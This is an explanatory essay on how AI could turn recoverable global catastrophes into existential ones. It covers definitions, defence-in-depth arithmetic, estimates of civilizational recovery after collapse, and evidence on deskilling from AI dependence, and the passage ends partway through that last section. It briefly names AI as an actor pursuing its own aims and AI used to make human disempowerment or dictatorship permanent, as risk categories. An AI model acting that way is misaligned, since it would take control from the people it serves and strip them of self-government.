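# How AI could turn recoverable global catastrophes into existential ones

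## What makes a global catastrophe existential?

A global catastrophe is an event that kills a large share of humanity, or wrecks the systems humanity lives by, across the whole world. Examples include a bad enough pandemic, a nuclear war or a long loss of electricity on several continents. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential. A global catastrophe is not existential if survivors can rebuild. Artificial intelligence (AI) matters here because it may change both how often catastrophes happen and what survivors can do afterwards, and it could improve one while worsening the other.

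Researchers have no agreed threshold for "global". One definition is a single disaster that kills at least 10% of everyone alive. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord mentions it in the Future of Life Institute's *The Precipice* (2020), a podcast episode about his book, and thinks the Black Death may have reached that mark. It killed between a quarter and a half of the people in Europe and perhaps 10% of people worldwide, but civilization did not collapse. A death count alone would miss a disaster that destroys power, transport and food distribution first and kills people later.

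A global catastrophe is sub-existential if humanity can still recover from it. Recovery means regaining enough capacity and self-government for a good long-term future, even if the states, currencies and machines are different from before. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called such disasters "endurable", though he added that this does not mean acceptable. His examples were a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade.

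In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) graded risks by scope (how many people, over how many generations) and by severity. A risk is existential if its harm is "crushing", meaning death or a permanent and drastic drop in quality of life, and falls on all or almost all future generations. Whether a disaster is existential therefore depends more on how far its effects extend into the future than on how many people it kills today.

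Bostrom illustrates the point with a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit believed that most people see the greater difference between peace and the 99% war. He saw a much greater one between the two wars, since the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years and extinction would erase all the history humanity could have in that time. But this assumes that the surviving 1% eventually rebuild. If they never do, the loss from the 99% war is much closer to the loss from extinction than Parfit thought.

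### Three permanent endings

*The precipice* (Ord, 2020) sorts existential catastrophes by the future humanity gets stuck in: a world without humans, a world without civilization, or a world whose civilization survives in a terrible form. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists nearly the same outcomes: extinction, irreversible civilizational collapse and permanent human disempowerment.

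Extinction is the hardest of these outcomes to reach. People are scattered around the world, and some depend on modern infrastructure far less than others, so a catastrophe that destroyed every large institution would not kill everyone without some further cause of death. A collapse might also lead to extinction more slowly, by leaving a small, weakened population that dies out centuries later in a disaster an advanced society would have easily survived.

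Civilizational collapse is a large and lasting loss of the organisation, industry and technology that sustain modern societies. It becomes existential only if it is permanent. Bostrom writes that one might expect people to rebuild even after a complete collapse, so a plausible account of permanent collapse has to explain why they would not. Any argument that AI could make a collapse permanent has to include such an explanation. Bostrom's standard for recovery is "technological maturity", roughly the greatest productivity and control over nature that anyone could feasibly achieve. A society that fell back to the technology of 1900 and stayed there forever would not meet this high standard, however pleasant life was. Under the looser standard of a good long-term future, it is harder to say whether that outcome would be existential.

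The third ending is the permanent loss of human self-government, and the two versions of it above are not quite the same. People might live in material comfort with no influence over where civilization goes, which is disempowerment but perhaps not dystopia. Or a few human rulers might permanently oppress everyone else, which is clearly a dystopia, although some humans still have all the influence they want. Sienicki and Sienicki don't specify how widely influence has to spread among people before humanity as a whole counts as having it. "Loss of self-government" covers both rule by AI systems and rule by a small group that nobody can remove. Either could last through lock-in, an event after which some feature of society is very unlikely to change.

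Greaves (2023) argues in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that defining existential catastrophe as extinction alone leaves out outcomes that seem similarly bad. One of her cases is a war or pandemic after which a much smaller population lives at subsistence level and advanced civilization never emerges again.

The drawback of wider definitions is that nobody can observe permanence. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that takes over the world and uses powerful AI to make its rule unbreakable. Only the inner circle knows this, so everyone else rationally keeps hoping for a revolt that cannot succeed. In her view, the existential catastrophe happened at the takeover, even if no outsider ever finds out. Collapse raises the same difficulty, since survivors who have not rebuilt after two hundred years might still do so in the next two hundred. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish failure to recover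 by some date from irreversible loss, which they insist needs its own evidence.

Greaves also considers defining an event as existential if it removes a large fraction of the *expected* value of humanity's future. She suggests that 90% would count as "large", and that 50% would also be reasonable. Under this definition, a war that cut the chance of recovery from near certainty to one in twenty would be existential on the day it happened, even if humanity later recovered. This definition is sensible, but adding up risks is simpler if we classify catastrophes by their outcome, so that a catastrophe is existential if humanity never recovers from it. The non-recovery probability is the chance of that, given that the catastrophe has happened.

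### Prevention, response and resilience

The chance of a permanent ending depends on several defences, and they can fail separately. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), distinguish three. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting. Response keeps one that has started from growing to global scale. Resilience keeps a global catastrophe from ending in extinction, and in their usage it means humanity's ability to recover in a way that allows long-term survival. To kill off humanity a threat has to get past all three, so they write its probability as a product:

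*p = c × g × e*

Here *c* is the chance that the threat causes a catastrophe, *g* the chance that the catastrophe then becomes global, and *e* the chance that the global catastrophe then ends in extinction. The non-recovery probability is like *e* but also counts the other two permanent endings.

Because the three factors multiply, halving any one of them halves the total. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that planners should look for the factor they can halve the most times for a given amount of money. They also conclude that a large budget should usually be spread across all three layers, since the cheap improvements in any one soon run out. Large asteroid impacts are one exception. They do global damage almost at once, so *g* is close to 1 and money does more good in deflecting asteroids or securing food.

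They acknowledge that their analysis leaves out interactions between the layers. Their example is a pandemic in which travel restrictions slow both the spread and research on a treatment. This omission matters a good deal for AI because a single technology could work in every layer. The same software might spot an outbreak early but, over twenty years of reliable service, leave few people who can run a health system without it.

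Changes of that second kind are existential risk factors. *Existential risk factor*, a short entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, takes the concept from Ord and defines it as anything that increases the probability of an existential catastrophe. A factor need not be able to end humanity by itself. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that a regional war can be one if it undermines the international cooperation on which other defences rely. A global catastrophe can be one too, since it might combine with a second disaster to end humanity when neither could have done so alone. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give a smaller-scale parallel from aviation. The deadliest accident in aviation history was a runway collision between two aircraft at an airport crowded with traffic diverted by a terrorist attack at another airport. The congestion ruled out the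 usual precaution of separate routes for taxiing and take-off.

Some risk factors build up without any incident. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say that growing specialisation and global interdependence may wear down resilience, for example. AI dependence, in which essential work can no longer be done adequately if AI systems stop, would be another such factor. A water utility can use AI heavily without depending on it. It might let AI control its pumps but keep a crew who can run them by hand, and drill them every spring. If the crew retires and nobody trains a new one, the utility becomes dependent on AI, even though its customers notice no change in their water.

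Dependence becomes more dangerous when many organisations share the same supplier. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish two mechanisms. In a common-mode failure, several services stop together because they share a component or a weakness. In propagation, one service stops and causes others that depend on it to stop. Both can happen at once, and simultaneous failures do not by themselves prove a cascade. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise against storing the plan for a power cut on a computer, and their advice largely applies here too.

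### The arithmetic, and what it cannot show

Sienicki and Sienicki connect catastrophe to permanent loss with one line of probability theory:

*existential risk through catastrophes = probability of catastrophe × non-recovery probability*

The rule was developed for catastrophes in which AI plays a part, but it holds for any catastrophe, including a natural plague. The two factors, the probability of a catastrophe and the probability that it becomes existential, need not be independent, because the second is already conditional on the first. Existential outcomes that arrive without any catastrophe, such as a slow and peaceful surrender of authority to machines, need a separate term. Total existential risk is the sum of that term and the product of the two factors.

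This accounting identity separates two questions that people tend to answer together. It is true whatever numbers go in, so it makes no predictions and is not evidence that AI is dangerous or safe. It also does not show that the catastrophe caused the permanent loss rather than just preceding it.

Existential risk can rise even as catastrophes become less likely, as an invented example shows. Suppose that over some period the chance of a global catastrophe is 10% and the non-recovery probability is 5%. The existential risk from catastrophes is then 0.5%. Now suppose AI helps the world detect outbreaks and defuse crises, which halves the chance of catastrophe to 5%. Over the same period, dependence on AI spreads and the non-recovery probability triples to 15%. The existential risk is then 0.75%, or 1.5 times what it was.

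Judged only by expected deaths in the disasters themselves, the world with AI is better, as long as its catastrophes are no larger. But if AI halves the chance of catastrophe, existential risk still rises if AI more than doubles the probability of not recovering from one. How much real AI systems would change either probability is an empirical question, and the invented numbers here are not evidence about it.

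The identity is also easy to misread. Sienicki and Sienicki note that an intervention may prevent mainly the recoverable catastrophes, which lowers overall risk but worsens the odds of recovery *given a catastrophe*. For example, the original 10% could be made up of two kinds of event that exclude each other: mild catastrophes, with an 8% chance and 1% non-recovery, and severe ones, with a 2% chance and 21% non-recovery. In this example, AI prevents half of the mild catastrophes and changes nothing else.

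| | Chance before | Existential risk before | Chance after | Existential risk after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild (1% non-recovery) | 8% | 0.08% | 4% | 0.04% |
| Severe (21% non-recovery) | 2% | 0.42% | 2% | 0.42% |
| Together | 10% | 0.50% | 6% | 0.46% |
| Average non-recovery | | 5% | | about 7.7% |

Existential risk falls from 0.50% to 0.46%, but the average chance of not recovering from a catastrophe rises from 5% to about 7.7%. Survivors of any given catastrophe are no worse off than before. The average rises because it no longer includes the catastrophes that were easiest to recover from, much as a hospital's death rate rises when its healthier patients stay home.

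The average can also mislead in the other direction. If AI doubled the chance of a mild catastrophe to 16%, average non-recovery would fall to about 3.2%, which looks like progress, but existential risk would rise to 0.58%. Judging whether AI damages recovery requires comparing the same pandemic or war with and without AI. In the table, such damage would appear as an increase in the 21% figure. If dependence on AI raised that figure to 25% while AI still prevented half of the mild events, existential risk would be 0.54%, and the gain from prevention would be gone.

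### Three roles of AI

So far "AI" has stood for three things that affect these numbers differently. The first is a service that does harm only when it fails, either because the failure starts a catastrophe or because it leaves people helpless in one that began elsewhere. The second is an actor that does harm while it runs. This includes a system with its own aims and, in a looser sense of "actor", a system that faithfully serves someone who wants to kill or rule other people. The third is a tool that prevents catastrophes or gives survivors knowledge and labour they would otherwise lack.

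Sienicki and Sienicki divide the subject slightly differently. In AI-driven risk, a system's own decisions cause much of the harm; in AI-enabled risk, a person misuses the system; and sociotechnical risk arises from how people, institutions and machines interact. The harmful actor covers both AI-driven and AI-enabled risk, and dependence is mostly sociotechnical. Their categories cover only harms, so they leave out the helpful tool, although they acknowledge that AI can help power, water and health services better detect problems and respond to disruption.

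The roles also rest on opposite assumptions about whether the AI is still running. AI that fails as a service has stopped, whereas AI that attacks survivors, props up a tyrant or teaches people to repair a generator needs electricity, working chips and someone or something to maintain them. An argument that recovery fails because data centres have shut down cannot also rely on the same data centres to attack survivors at the same time. Both could happen in one catastrophe, but only to different systems, in different places or years apart.

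## How likely is civilization to recover from a collapse?

Even without accounting for AI, nobody has a good idea of how likely civilization is to recover from a collapse. Luisa Rodriguez, a researcher who wrote a series of articles on the subject, is one of the few people to have estimated the odds. *Civilisation resilience*, a short profile by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, reports her estimate for a nuclear war and nuclear winter that kill between 90% and 99.99% of people. She thinks civilization would still have a 90–97% chance of eventually recovering, which implies a 3–10% chance that it never would. The profile adds that all of this could be mistaken because so little research exists.

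Civilization can recover only if some survivors of the collapse stay alive and their descendants rebuild industry. Rodriguez has much more evidence about survival than about rebuilding.

### Would anyone survive?

In a 2020 post on the EA Forum, Rodriguez asked how likely a collapse is to cause human extinction within about a generation. By collapse she means that nearly all of the world's critical systems, such as industrial farming, power, water treatment and government, fail at once for more than six months. She examined three hypothetical catastrophes.

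| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Pandemic | Nuclear war | War with nuclear and biological weapons |
| Immediate deaths | 50% | 90% | 99.99% |
| Initial survivors | 4 billion | 800 million | 800,000 |
| Infrastructure damage | None | Major | Extensive |
| Climate | Unchanged | Nuclear winter | More severe nuclear winter |
| Survivors after famine, violence and other shocks | 10–100 million | Hundreds of thousands to hundreds of millions | Probably tens of thousands |
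| Extinction | "Exceedingly unlikely" | "Very unlikely" | "Fairly unlikely" |

She doubts that Case 1 would make civilization collapse everywhere, but she assumes a collapse anyway to see what would follow.

She first argues that survivors could live for a while on the stored food, bottled water, medicine and petrol left behind, and use that time to learn to farm and fish. She calls this the grace period, a term from *The Knowledge*, Lewis Dartnell's book on rebuilding civilization from scratch. Its length depends on how many people share the supplies. In Case 1, the supplies would last billions of survivors between several months and a year, so she expects most of those people to die in a violent scramble. The remaining 10–100 million could live on what was left for anywhere from a year to a decade or more. In Case 3, so few people remain that most food would spoil before anyone could eat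 it.

Rodriguez admits that these figures are shaky. In *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), a podcast interview, she gave a far shorter period for Case 1, from under a week to a couple of weeks. In *Rebuilding after apocalypse* (80,000 Hours, 2025), a compilation of interviews, David Denkenberger, an engineer who studies how to feed people through such disasters, estimates that the world's food stores would last a few months, which is closer to Rodriguez's written estimate.

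Many people would not need a grace period, because between one and two billion live by subsistence farming. Rodriguez estimates that even if half of them died and only a tenth of the rest kept what they needed to farm, more than 50 million people could still feed themselves. City dwellers would have a harder time. She gives the example of the Franklin Expedition, whose 100-odd members slowly died in the Arctic, while the local Inuit lived well there because they knew how to hunt. But she argues that modern survivors would have books, and when she searched a best-selling survival guide for the knowledge such explorers had lacked, she found almost all of it. Still, mastering a technique while hungry is much harder than reading about it, and she suggests, as further research, that someone take a guide and some camping gear outdoors and try the techniques.

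Repopulating the Earth would take few people. One estimate puts the minimum viable population, the number needed for enough genetic diversity, at 100–1,000. For example, about 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from some 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. This population has higher rates of several inherited diseases, but it grew quickly.

Survivors would also live in many separate groups, and humanity would go extinct only if all of them died out. If each of *n* groups has a probability *p* of dying out, and their fates are independent, the probability of extinction is *pⁿ*. With 800 groups that each have a 99% chance of dying out, this is about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 10,000 people, it rises to 45%. Rodriguez considers 99% too pessimistic for groups of that size and would go no higher than 90%, which lowers the probability of extinction to about 1 in 5,000. If the survivors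 of Case 3 gathered in only eight groups of 100,000, each with an 80% chance of dying out, the probability of extinction would be almost 17%.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that each group's survival is independent of the others'. If there were a 5% chance that a common cause killed every group, the chance of extinction would be at least 5%, however many groups there were. Rodriguez names several things that survivors would share, including the cold of a nuclear winter and the psychological shock of the disaster, and she warns that her calculation understates the risk of extinction to the extent that groups fail together.

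In Case 2, the survivors also face cold and radiation. Models of a war between the United States and Russia suggest cooling of 10–30°C in the Northern Hemisphere and 5–10°C in the Southern, so some farming would probably remain possible in places like Australia and New Zealand. For fallout, she starts from a 1983 study estimating that 10,000 megatons of nuclear explosions would make about 30% of the Northern Hemisphere lethal to adults. US and Russian arsenals now hold closer to 2,500 megatons, so she scales the area down to 7.5%. Millions or even billions of people could live in that area, but much of the world would avoid lethal fallout.

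A particular worry in Case 3 is that small bands of survivors might never find each other. She calculates that if bands of ten were spread evenly over the land, each would have to search an area about the size of Oxfordshire to meet another. This ignores mountains and oceans, and it assumes that people want to meet, when fear of infection could keep them apart for years. That fear is one of her two main uncertainties. The other is that she may have underestimated droughts, storms and epidemics after a collapse. She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

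She says she spent only 5–10 hours on whether people could live without modern systems, and about an hour each on whether bands of survivors would meet and whether they would survive natural disasters. Commenters on the post disagree with her in both directions. One finds Case 1 much too gloomy, because a pandemic that kills half of humanity also halves the need for food, and the survivors could run the better half of the farms and power plants. Another thinks frightened workers would stay at home and industry would stop, and adds that modern crops might yield less than traditional ones without artificial fertiliser and pesticides.

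### How much food would be left?

One way a catastrophe could cause a global famine is by reducing sunlight. In a large nuclear war, smoke from burning cities could rise into the upper atmosphere and dim the sun for years. Xia and colleagues (2022) modelled the soot's effects on crops, fisheries and livestock. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, reports their estimate that a war between India and Pakistan could kill over 2 billion people and one between Russia and the United States over 5 billion. The higher figure is roughly two-thirds of humanity, so Rodriguez's Case 2 is even harsher.

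The review also cites Reisner and colleagues, who predict less soot, spread less widely, and a milder outcome. The disagreement is hard to settle because the estimate depends on a long series of factors, each of them uncertain. Denkenberger lists them in the 80,000 Hours compilation: how many weapons explode, which cities they hit, how much burns, how much smoke forms, how high it rises, how well it blocks the sun and how crops respond.

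Losing industry would also cut harvests, even with normal sunlight. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2024) uses a statistical model to estimate yields of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat after a worldwide loss of electrical infrastructure. A solar storm, a cyberattack, nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere or a pandemic could each cause such a loss, which would stop the supply of fertiliser, pesticides and machinery. In the model, yields fall by 15–37% in the first year, depending on the crop. *Catastrophic risks to food*, from the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which Denkenberger directs, gives a loss of up to 48% of staple food production if industrial output collapses completely, and up to about 90% of all food production after a nuclear war.

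A 48% loss of staples would not necessarily starve 48% of people, because the world feeds about half of its grain to animals, according to Denkenberger, and people could eat much of it instead. But that grain would have to get from places with a surplus to places with a shortage, and the disaster that stopped the fertiliser factories would probably also have stopped the trucks and ships.

The two mechanisms could also occur together. Blouin, Jehn and Denkenberger (2024), in *Global Industrial Disruption Following Nuclear War*, argue that a war between major powers could break supply chains and disable industry worldwide, even far from where the weapons hit. People would then face a nuclear winter without much of the equipment that would help them adapt to it.

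Denkenberger proposes surviving a loss of sunlight with what he calls resilient foods, which people can produce when ordinary farming fails. Relying on stored food alone would be impractical, because five years' supply for seven billion people would fill a line of oil drums long enough to reach the Moon and back 40 times. In 2011 he read a paper which suggested that mushrooms growing on dead trees might dominate the world after humans went extinct, and he wondered why people shouldn't just eat the mushrooms. He then looked at other ways to turn dead plants, and even fossil fuels, into food. Fish, seaweed and hardy crops could also help.

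*Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* examines whether such foods could make a balanced diet after a war that puts 150 million tonnes of soot into the atmosphere. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* does a similar analysis for New Zealand, assuming all its foreign trade has ended. Studies like these can show that a diet is physically possible. But they rely on climate models, since nobody has observed a nuclear winter, and *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* also lists the state of industry, energy and trade as a large uncertainty. Politics also matters. A comment on Rodriguez's post says ALLFED has found crops that could probably grow in the tropics during a nuclear winter, but farmers now mostly plant them far from there, so someone would have to ship the seeds.

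Rodriguez points out in the Wiblin and Harris interview that critics of resilient foods mostly say the foods are hard to scale up, which matters enormously for whether billions of people live but much less for whether a few hundred thousand do.

### From subsistence to industry

If some people survive and can feed themselves, they could still remain poor farmers for a very long time. But even a thousand years without industry would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe if their descendants eventually rebuild.

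Population is probably the easier part of recovery. At the fastest growth on record, about 2.2% a year in the 1960s, humanity could regain its present numbers within about a century of losing 90% of its people. At 1% a year, which Rodriguez takes as typical of farming societies, it would take about 240 years to recover from that loss and about 1,200 years to recover from a loss of 99.999%. Her interviewer, Rob Wiblin, estimated that recovery would take about 7,000 years if 99.9% of people died and the population grew by only 0.1% a year. Humans lived as hunter-gatherers for 100,000 years or more without dying out, so the risk of extinction from natural causes over a few thousand years should be low.

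Rodriguez's best guess is that recovering technology would take a couple of thousand years at most. She starts from the tens of thousands of years that people took to get from hunting to industry, and shortens this because survivors would know that advanced technology is possible and would have surviving examples of it. The size of that reduction is her judgement, not the result of a calculation.

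The most common objection to the idea that civilization would recover is that survivors would lack fuel. The first industrial societies used easily reached coal and oil, and much of that is gone. Rodriguez replies that one surface mine, which she thinks is in Montana, holds more coal than people burned in the first 60 or 70 years of the Industrial Revolution, and that survivors could dig it out with shovels. In the 80,000 Hours compilation, Dartnell agrees about coal but expects oil to be hard to get.

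For places without coal he suggests charcoal, which Brazil still uses to make much of its steel. Forests would grow back over abandoned farms in a decade or two. He also imagines medieval-style windmills driving simple generators, since copper wire and magnets are not difficult to make once someone knows how. These substitutes would work best while the population is small. Once it grew, farms and forests would compete for land again, as they did in Elizabethan England, where people had cut down the woods near towns and firewood prices rose.

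Metals are less of a problem, because survivors could melt down and reuse much of the metal in cities. They could not do this with rubber, because heating changes its properties. Fertiliser would be scarcer too, since people have already dug up most of the island deposits of bird droppings that once supplied phosphorus. Crops would still grow, but with lower yields.

Lost knowledge is harder to assess. Rodriguez found no occupation that was both vital and rare enough to vanish if 99% of people died. A power grid depends on knowledge spread across many workers and manuals, so some of it would survive nearly anywhere. If 99.99% died, she expects that some critical jobs would have nobody left who could do them.

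Books would help survivors rebuild, but they can rot within years in humid climates, though they may last for centuries in dry ones. Rodriguez puts the number of libraries in the world at about 120,000 and expects dozens or hundreds to survive even a nuclear war. Survivors would need printing presses before the books decayed, because copying by hand takes so much work that people would save only a few texts. The most valuable ideas may be short. Dartnell would choose to pass on germ theory, along with instructions for making a microscope. He made glass himself in a weekend from sand, seashells and soda ash.

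But books cannot hold all of a skilled worker's tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and cannot fully write down. Rodriguez found one example of a technology that a country wanted and had blueprints for but could not reproduce: a missile design that spies had stolen during the Cold War. Skills can also fade in small groups, because each generation copies the last imperfectly and, with few learners, there may be nobody who matches the best teacher. Rodriguez says this is why at least one group in Tasmania lost the ability to make fire.

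Computers would probably return late in a recovery. A laptop could stay recognizable in a basement for centuries, but making a new one takes a large population and many supporting industries.

### What past recoveries show

Hiroshima recovered very quickly from the atomic bomb. The bomb and its radiation killed about a third of the population, and blast and fire destroyed 90% of the buildings. Yet trains ran on the second day, telephones worked within two or three days, water pumps worked within days, and surviving houses had power within about a month. This is good evidence that people cooperate and improvise after terrible destruction, but weak evidence about global collapse, because the rest of Japan could send Hiroshima food, engineers and spare parts.

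The Black Death comes closer in scale. Surviving workers could demand higher wages because labour was scarce and each person had more land. Some historians see it as a precursor of the Industrial Revolution, though Rodriguez does not know whether they are right. The plague left fields, tools and buildings intact, and nearly all survivors had grown up among people who farmed. It is a fair comparison for a Case 1 pandemic in poor farming regions, but not for a nuclear war or a modern city.

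The western Roman Empire fell more slowly and less completely than many people think, and the eastern empire and civilizations elsewhere carried on. But some technology was lost. Although Roman concrete remained visible across Europe, nobody used concrete in the modern way until about 1800, according to Rodriguez. Survivors of a collapse may fail to remake a useful technology even when examples of it are all around them.

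After centuries of resisting foreign technology, Japan's rulers sent observers to Europe in the nineteenth century. The observers brought machines home, and Japanese workers took them apart and copied them. Japan industrialised very fast, but it had a stable state behind the effort and could visit working factories. Survivors of a global collapse would also have machines to copy, but perhaps no working factories to visit.

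Luke Kemp, who studies the collapse of societies, argues that a modern collapse would be worse than earlier ones. Interdependence is one good reason to think so. Rodriguez describes an experiment in which participants ran imaginary power companies that each supplied ten cities. When they could shift spare power between cities, they were 35 times more likely to suffer a total failure than when they could not. Sharing reserves saves firms money in ordinary years, but in a very bad year they all run short together. Hyper-specialisation adds to the danger, since a microchip maker that builds each component in a different factory can lose its whole output if one factory fails.

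Rodriguez accepts that modern systems are more fragile, but thinks there is a limit to the damage. Once trade and communication have broken down, the survivors live in separate communities that no longer depend on each other, much as people did before industry. This is a better argument for survival than for rebuilding. Separate communities are hard to wipe out, but they would struggle to make fertiliser, steel or electronics, which take large markets and many specialists. There is little historical evidence on whether they could rebuild, because no industrial civilization has ever collapsed worldwide and then recovered.

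### A model of repeated collapse

*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) uses simulations to study recovery, partly to learn whether astronomers could detect civilizations elsewhere. It uses a measure called the duty cycle, which is the share of its time a civilization is technologically active. A civilization that is active for 200 years and then dormant for 50 has a duty cycle of 200/250, or 80%. If it is dormant for 100 years instead, its duty cycle is 200/300, or about 67%.

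The model simulates each of ten imagined futures for 1,000 years, one year at a time. The table lists the model's variables and their values for "Living with the Land", a future in which a few people rule a society with scarce resources.

| Variable | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *R₀* | Initial stock of resources | 600 |
| *δ* | Resources used per active year | 2.5 |
| *r* | Technology gained per active year | 0.006 |
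| *h* | Yearly chance of collapse from an outside shock | 0 |
| *c_f* | Share of technology that survives a collapse | 0.2 |
| *r_d* | Years of dormancy after a collapse | 100 |
| *r_f* | Share of the initial resources available afterwards | 0.10 |

In each active year, technology *T* rises by *r* and the resource stock *R* falls by *δ*:

*T(next year) = T + r*

*R(next year) = R − δ*

In the model, civilization collapses when resources (*R*) reach zero or when a random draw triggers an outside shock. Technology then drops from *T* to *c_f × T*, and resources drop to zero. Nothing changes for *r_d* years, after which resources return to *r_f × R₀* and growth resumes.

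In "Living with the Land", the initial stock of 600 units, used at 2.5 units a year, lasts 240 years. After a century of dormancy, only 60 units return, enough for 24 years before the next collapse. This 124-year cycle repeats, so the civilization is active for about 38% of the millennium, the lowest share among the ten futures. The highest is 100%, in two futures where the modellers set both resource use and outside shocks to zero, so collapse cannot happen.

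Blanco and colleagues ran each future 200 times with small random changes to most of the values. Seven of the ten collapsed in every run. When the team varied one input at a time, resource depletion (*δ*) and the recovery fraction (*r_f*) usually mattered most. The exception was a high-risk future with a 0.5% yearly chance of an outside shock, where that chance mattered more. Near certain thresholds, small changes moved a civilization from mostly dormant to mostly active.

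Under the model's rules, each active period after the first collapse lasts *r_f × R₀ / δ* years if there are no outside shocks, so its length is proportional to *r_f* and inversely proportional to *δ*. The results also depend on the ranges the modellers chose, which vary *δ* by a factor of 25 and *r_f* by a factor of eight. The modellers say their values for collapse and recovery are "not based on empirical observation". They chose them to fit each future scenario, including assumptions about how different forms of government cope with collapse.

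The model also assumes much of what we would want to learn about recovery. Resources always return after the dormant period, so the model cannot estimate the probability that civilization never recovers. Technology never affects resources, collapse or the length of dormancy. A society that keeps 20% of its technology therefore restarts after the same delay as one that keeps 90%, unless the modeller changes the delay by hand, and the authors leave *c_f* out of their comparison because it has almost no effect. Real survivors who had lost the skills to run a water system would surely take longer. The model does show that recovering quickly is of limited use if the resources for staying active are nearly gone.

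### Recovering into the same danger

Even a full recovery might not protect humanity from another collapse. Today's level of technology includes nuclear weapons and the means to engineer pathogens, so a society that regained it would face the dangers that may have destroyed its predecessor. Rodriguez takes this possibility seriously in the Wiblin and Harris interview. Humanity could collapse repeatedly, each time because of a different weapon, until a natural disaster or bad luck prevented another recovery.

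How much this matters depends on the chance of getting through the dangerous period on each attempt. In an invented example, 95% of collapses are recoverable, a figure within Rodriguez's range. If a civilization at today's level has a 50% chance of reaching lasting safety and otherwise collapses, its chance of eventually reaching safety, over as many attempts as it gets, is about 95%. If it has only a 10% chance on each attempt, the eventual figure is about 69%. The second figure is lower because humanity has to recover many more times, even though its chance of recovering from each collapse is the same.

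In the example, every attempt is equally hard, which is unlikely. Later attempts might go better, since people who remembered a nuclear war could develop a strong culture against nuclear weapons, and those who knew about climate change could avoid it. They could also go worse, partly because fossil fuels might run out. Rodriguez thinks there is enough accessible fossil fuel for at least one more industrial revolution, but it might be gone by the tenth collapse. Rebuilding on coal would also add carbon to an atmosphere that may already be too warm, and the rebuilders might lack the large population and advanced electronics needed for solar or nuclear power. She considers this one of the most plausible routes to stagnation.

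The order of recovery could also matter. One comment on Rodriguez's post suggests that groups may regain the use of weapons of mass destruction before anyone has restored treaties, reliable chains of command or a balance of power. On that view, a partial collapse could be more dangerous than a total one, because some survivors would still have working weapons.

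## How does dependence on AI weaken a society's ability to recover?

Rodriguez estimated the odds of recovery in 2020 and 2021, before many people used AI at work. The survivors in her scenarios have the skills, equipment and supplies of a world that mostly ran without it. Dependence on AI could make recovery harder in four ways. People may lose skills or never learn them, and organisations may get rid of the staff and equipment they would need to work by hand. Services that share an AI model or a cloud provider may fail at the same time. Firms may also keep less in reserve as forecasting improves.

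Any of these can make an ordinary outage worse, but an outage ends when someone fixes the fault. After a collapse, AI might be gone for decades, and survivors would have to do essential work with whatever abilities and tools they had left.

### Losing skills, or never learning them

The most discussed evidence of deskilling, the loss of human ability that follows when a machine takes over a task, comes from four endoscopy centres in Poland. In late 2021 they began using AI on some days to mark possible adenomas, which are precancerous growths, on the colonoscopy video. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared procedures done without AI in the three months before its arrival and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards,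 a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had almost 28 years' experience on average.

Something other than AI may explain the fall, because the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used it. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower detection, but more of them were men, which would raise it. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study does not report how long the doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which is when they inspect the bowel. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that two other measures did not decline significantly, which fits poorly with a real loss of skill. One of them, the average number of adenomas per procedure, fell by about a fifth, as the detection rate did, so the study may have been too small to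 confirm the decline. The other is a stronger objection, because the doctors found about as many advanced adenomas as before.

Okumura and colleagues (2025) followed more than 4,700 colonoscopies at a single centre for three years and found no decline in doctors' performance without AI. According to *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on their study, doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved even when the AI was off, and weaker ones stayed about the same. But the team included developers of the AI system and did not study beginners separately. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence on deskilling, the Polish one.

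Loss of skill would be hard to notice while people still have AI. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on a study of 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals. Where doctors had AI, the share of procedures that found an adenoma rose from 50.7% to 54.9%, while it fell slightly elsewhere. An accompanying editorial warned that trainees could come to depend on AI, and that it could hide their lack of skill until they had to work without it.

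Airline pilots have long worked with automation. At three large airlines, they flew by hand for an average of less than five minutes per flight, according to a regional safety paper from ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency. *ICAO Study*, by Massy-Beresford and Broderick, reports that an ICAO working group found many pilots relied too much on automation and had weak basic hand-flying skills.

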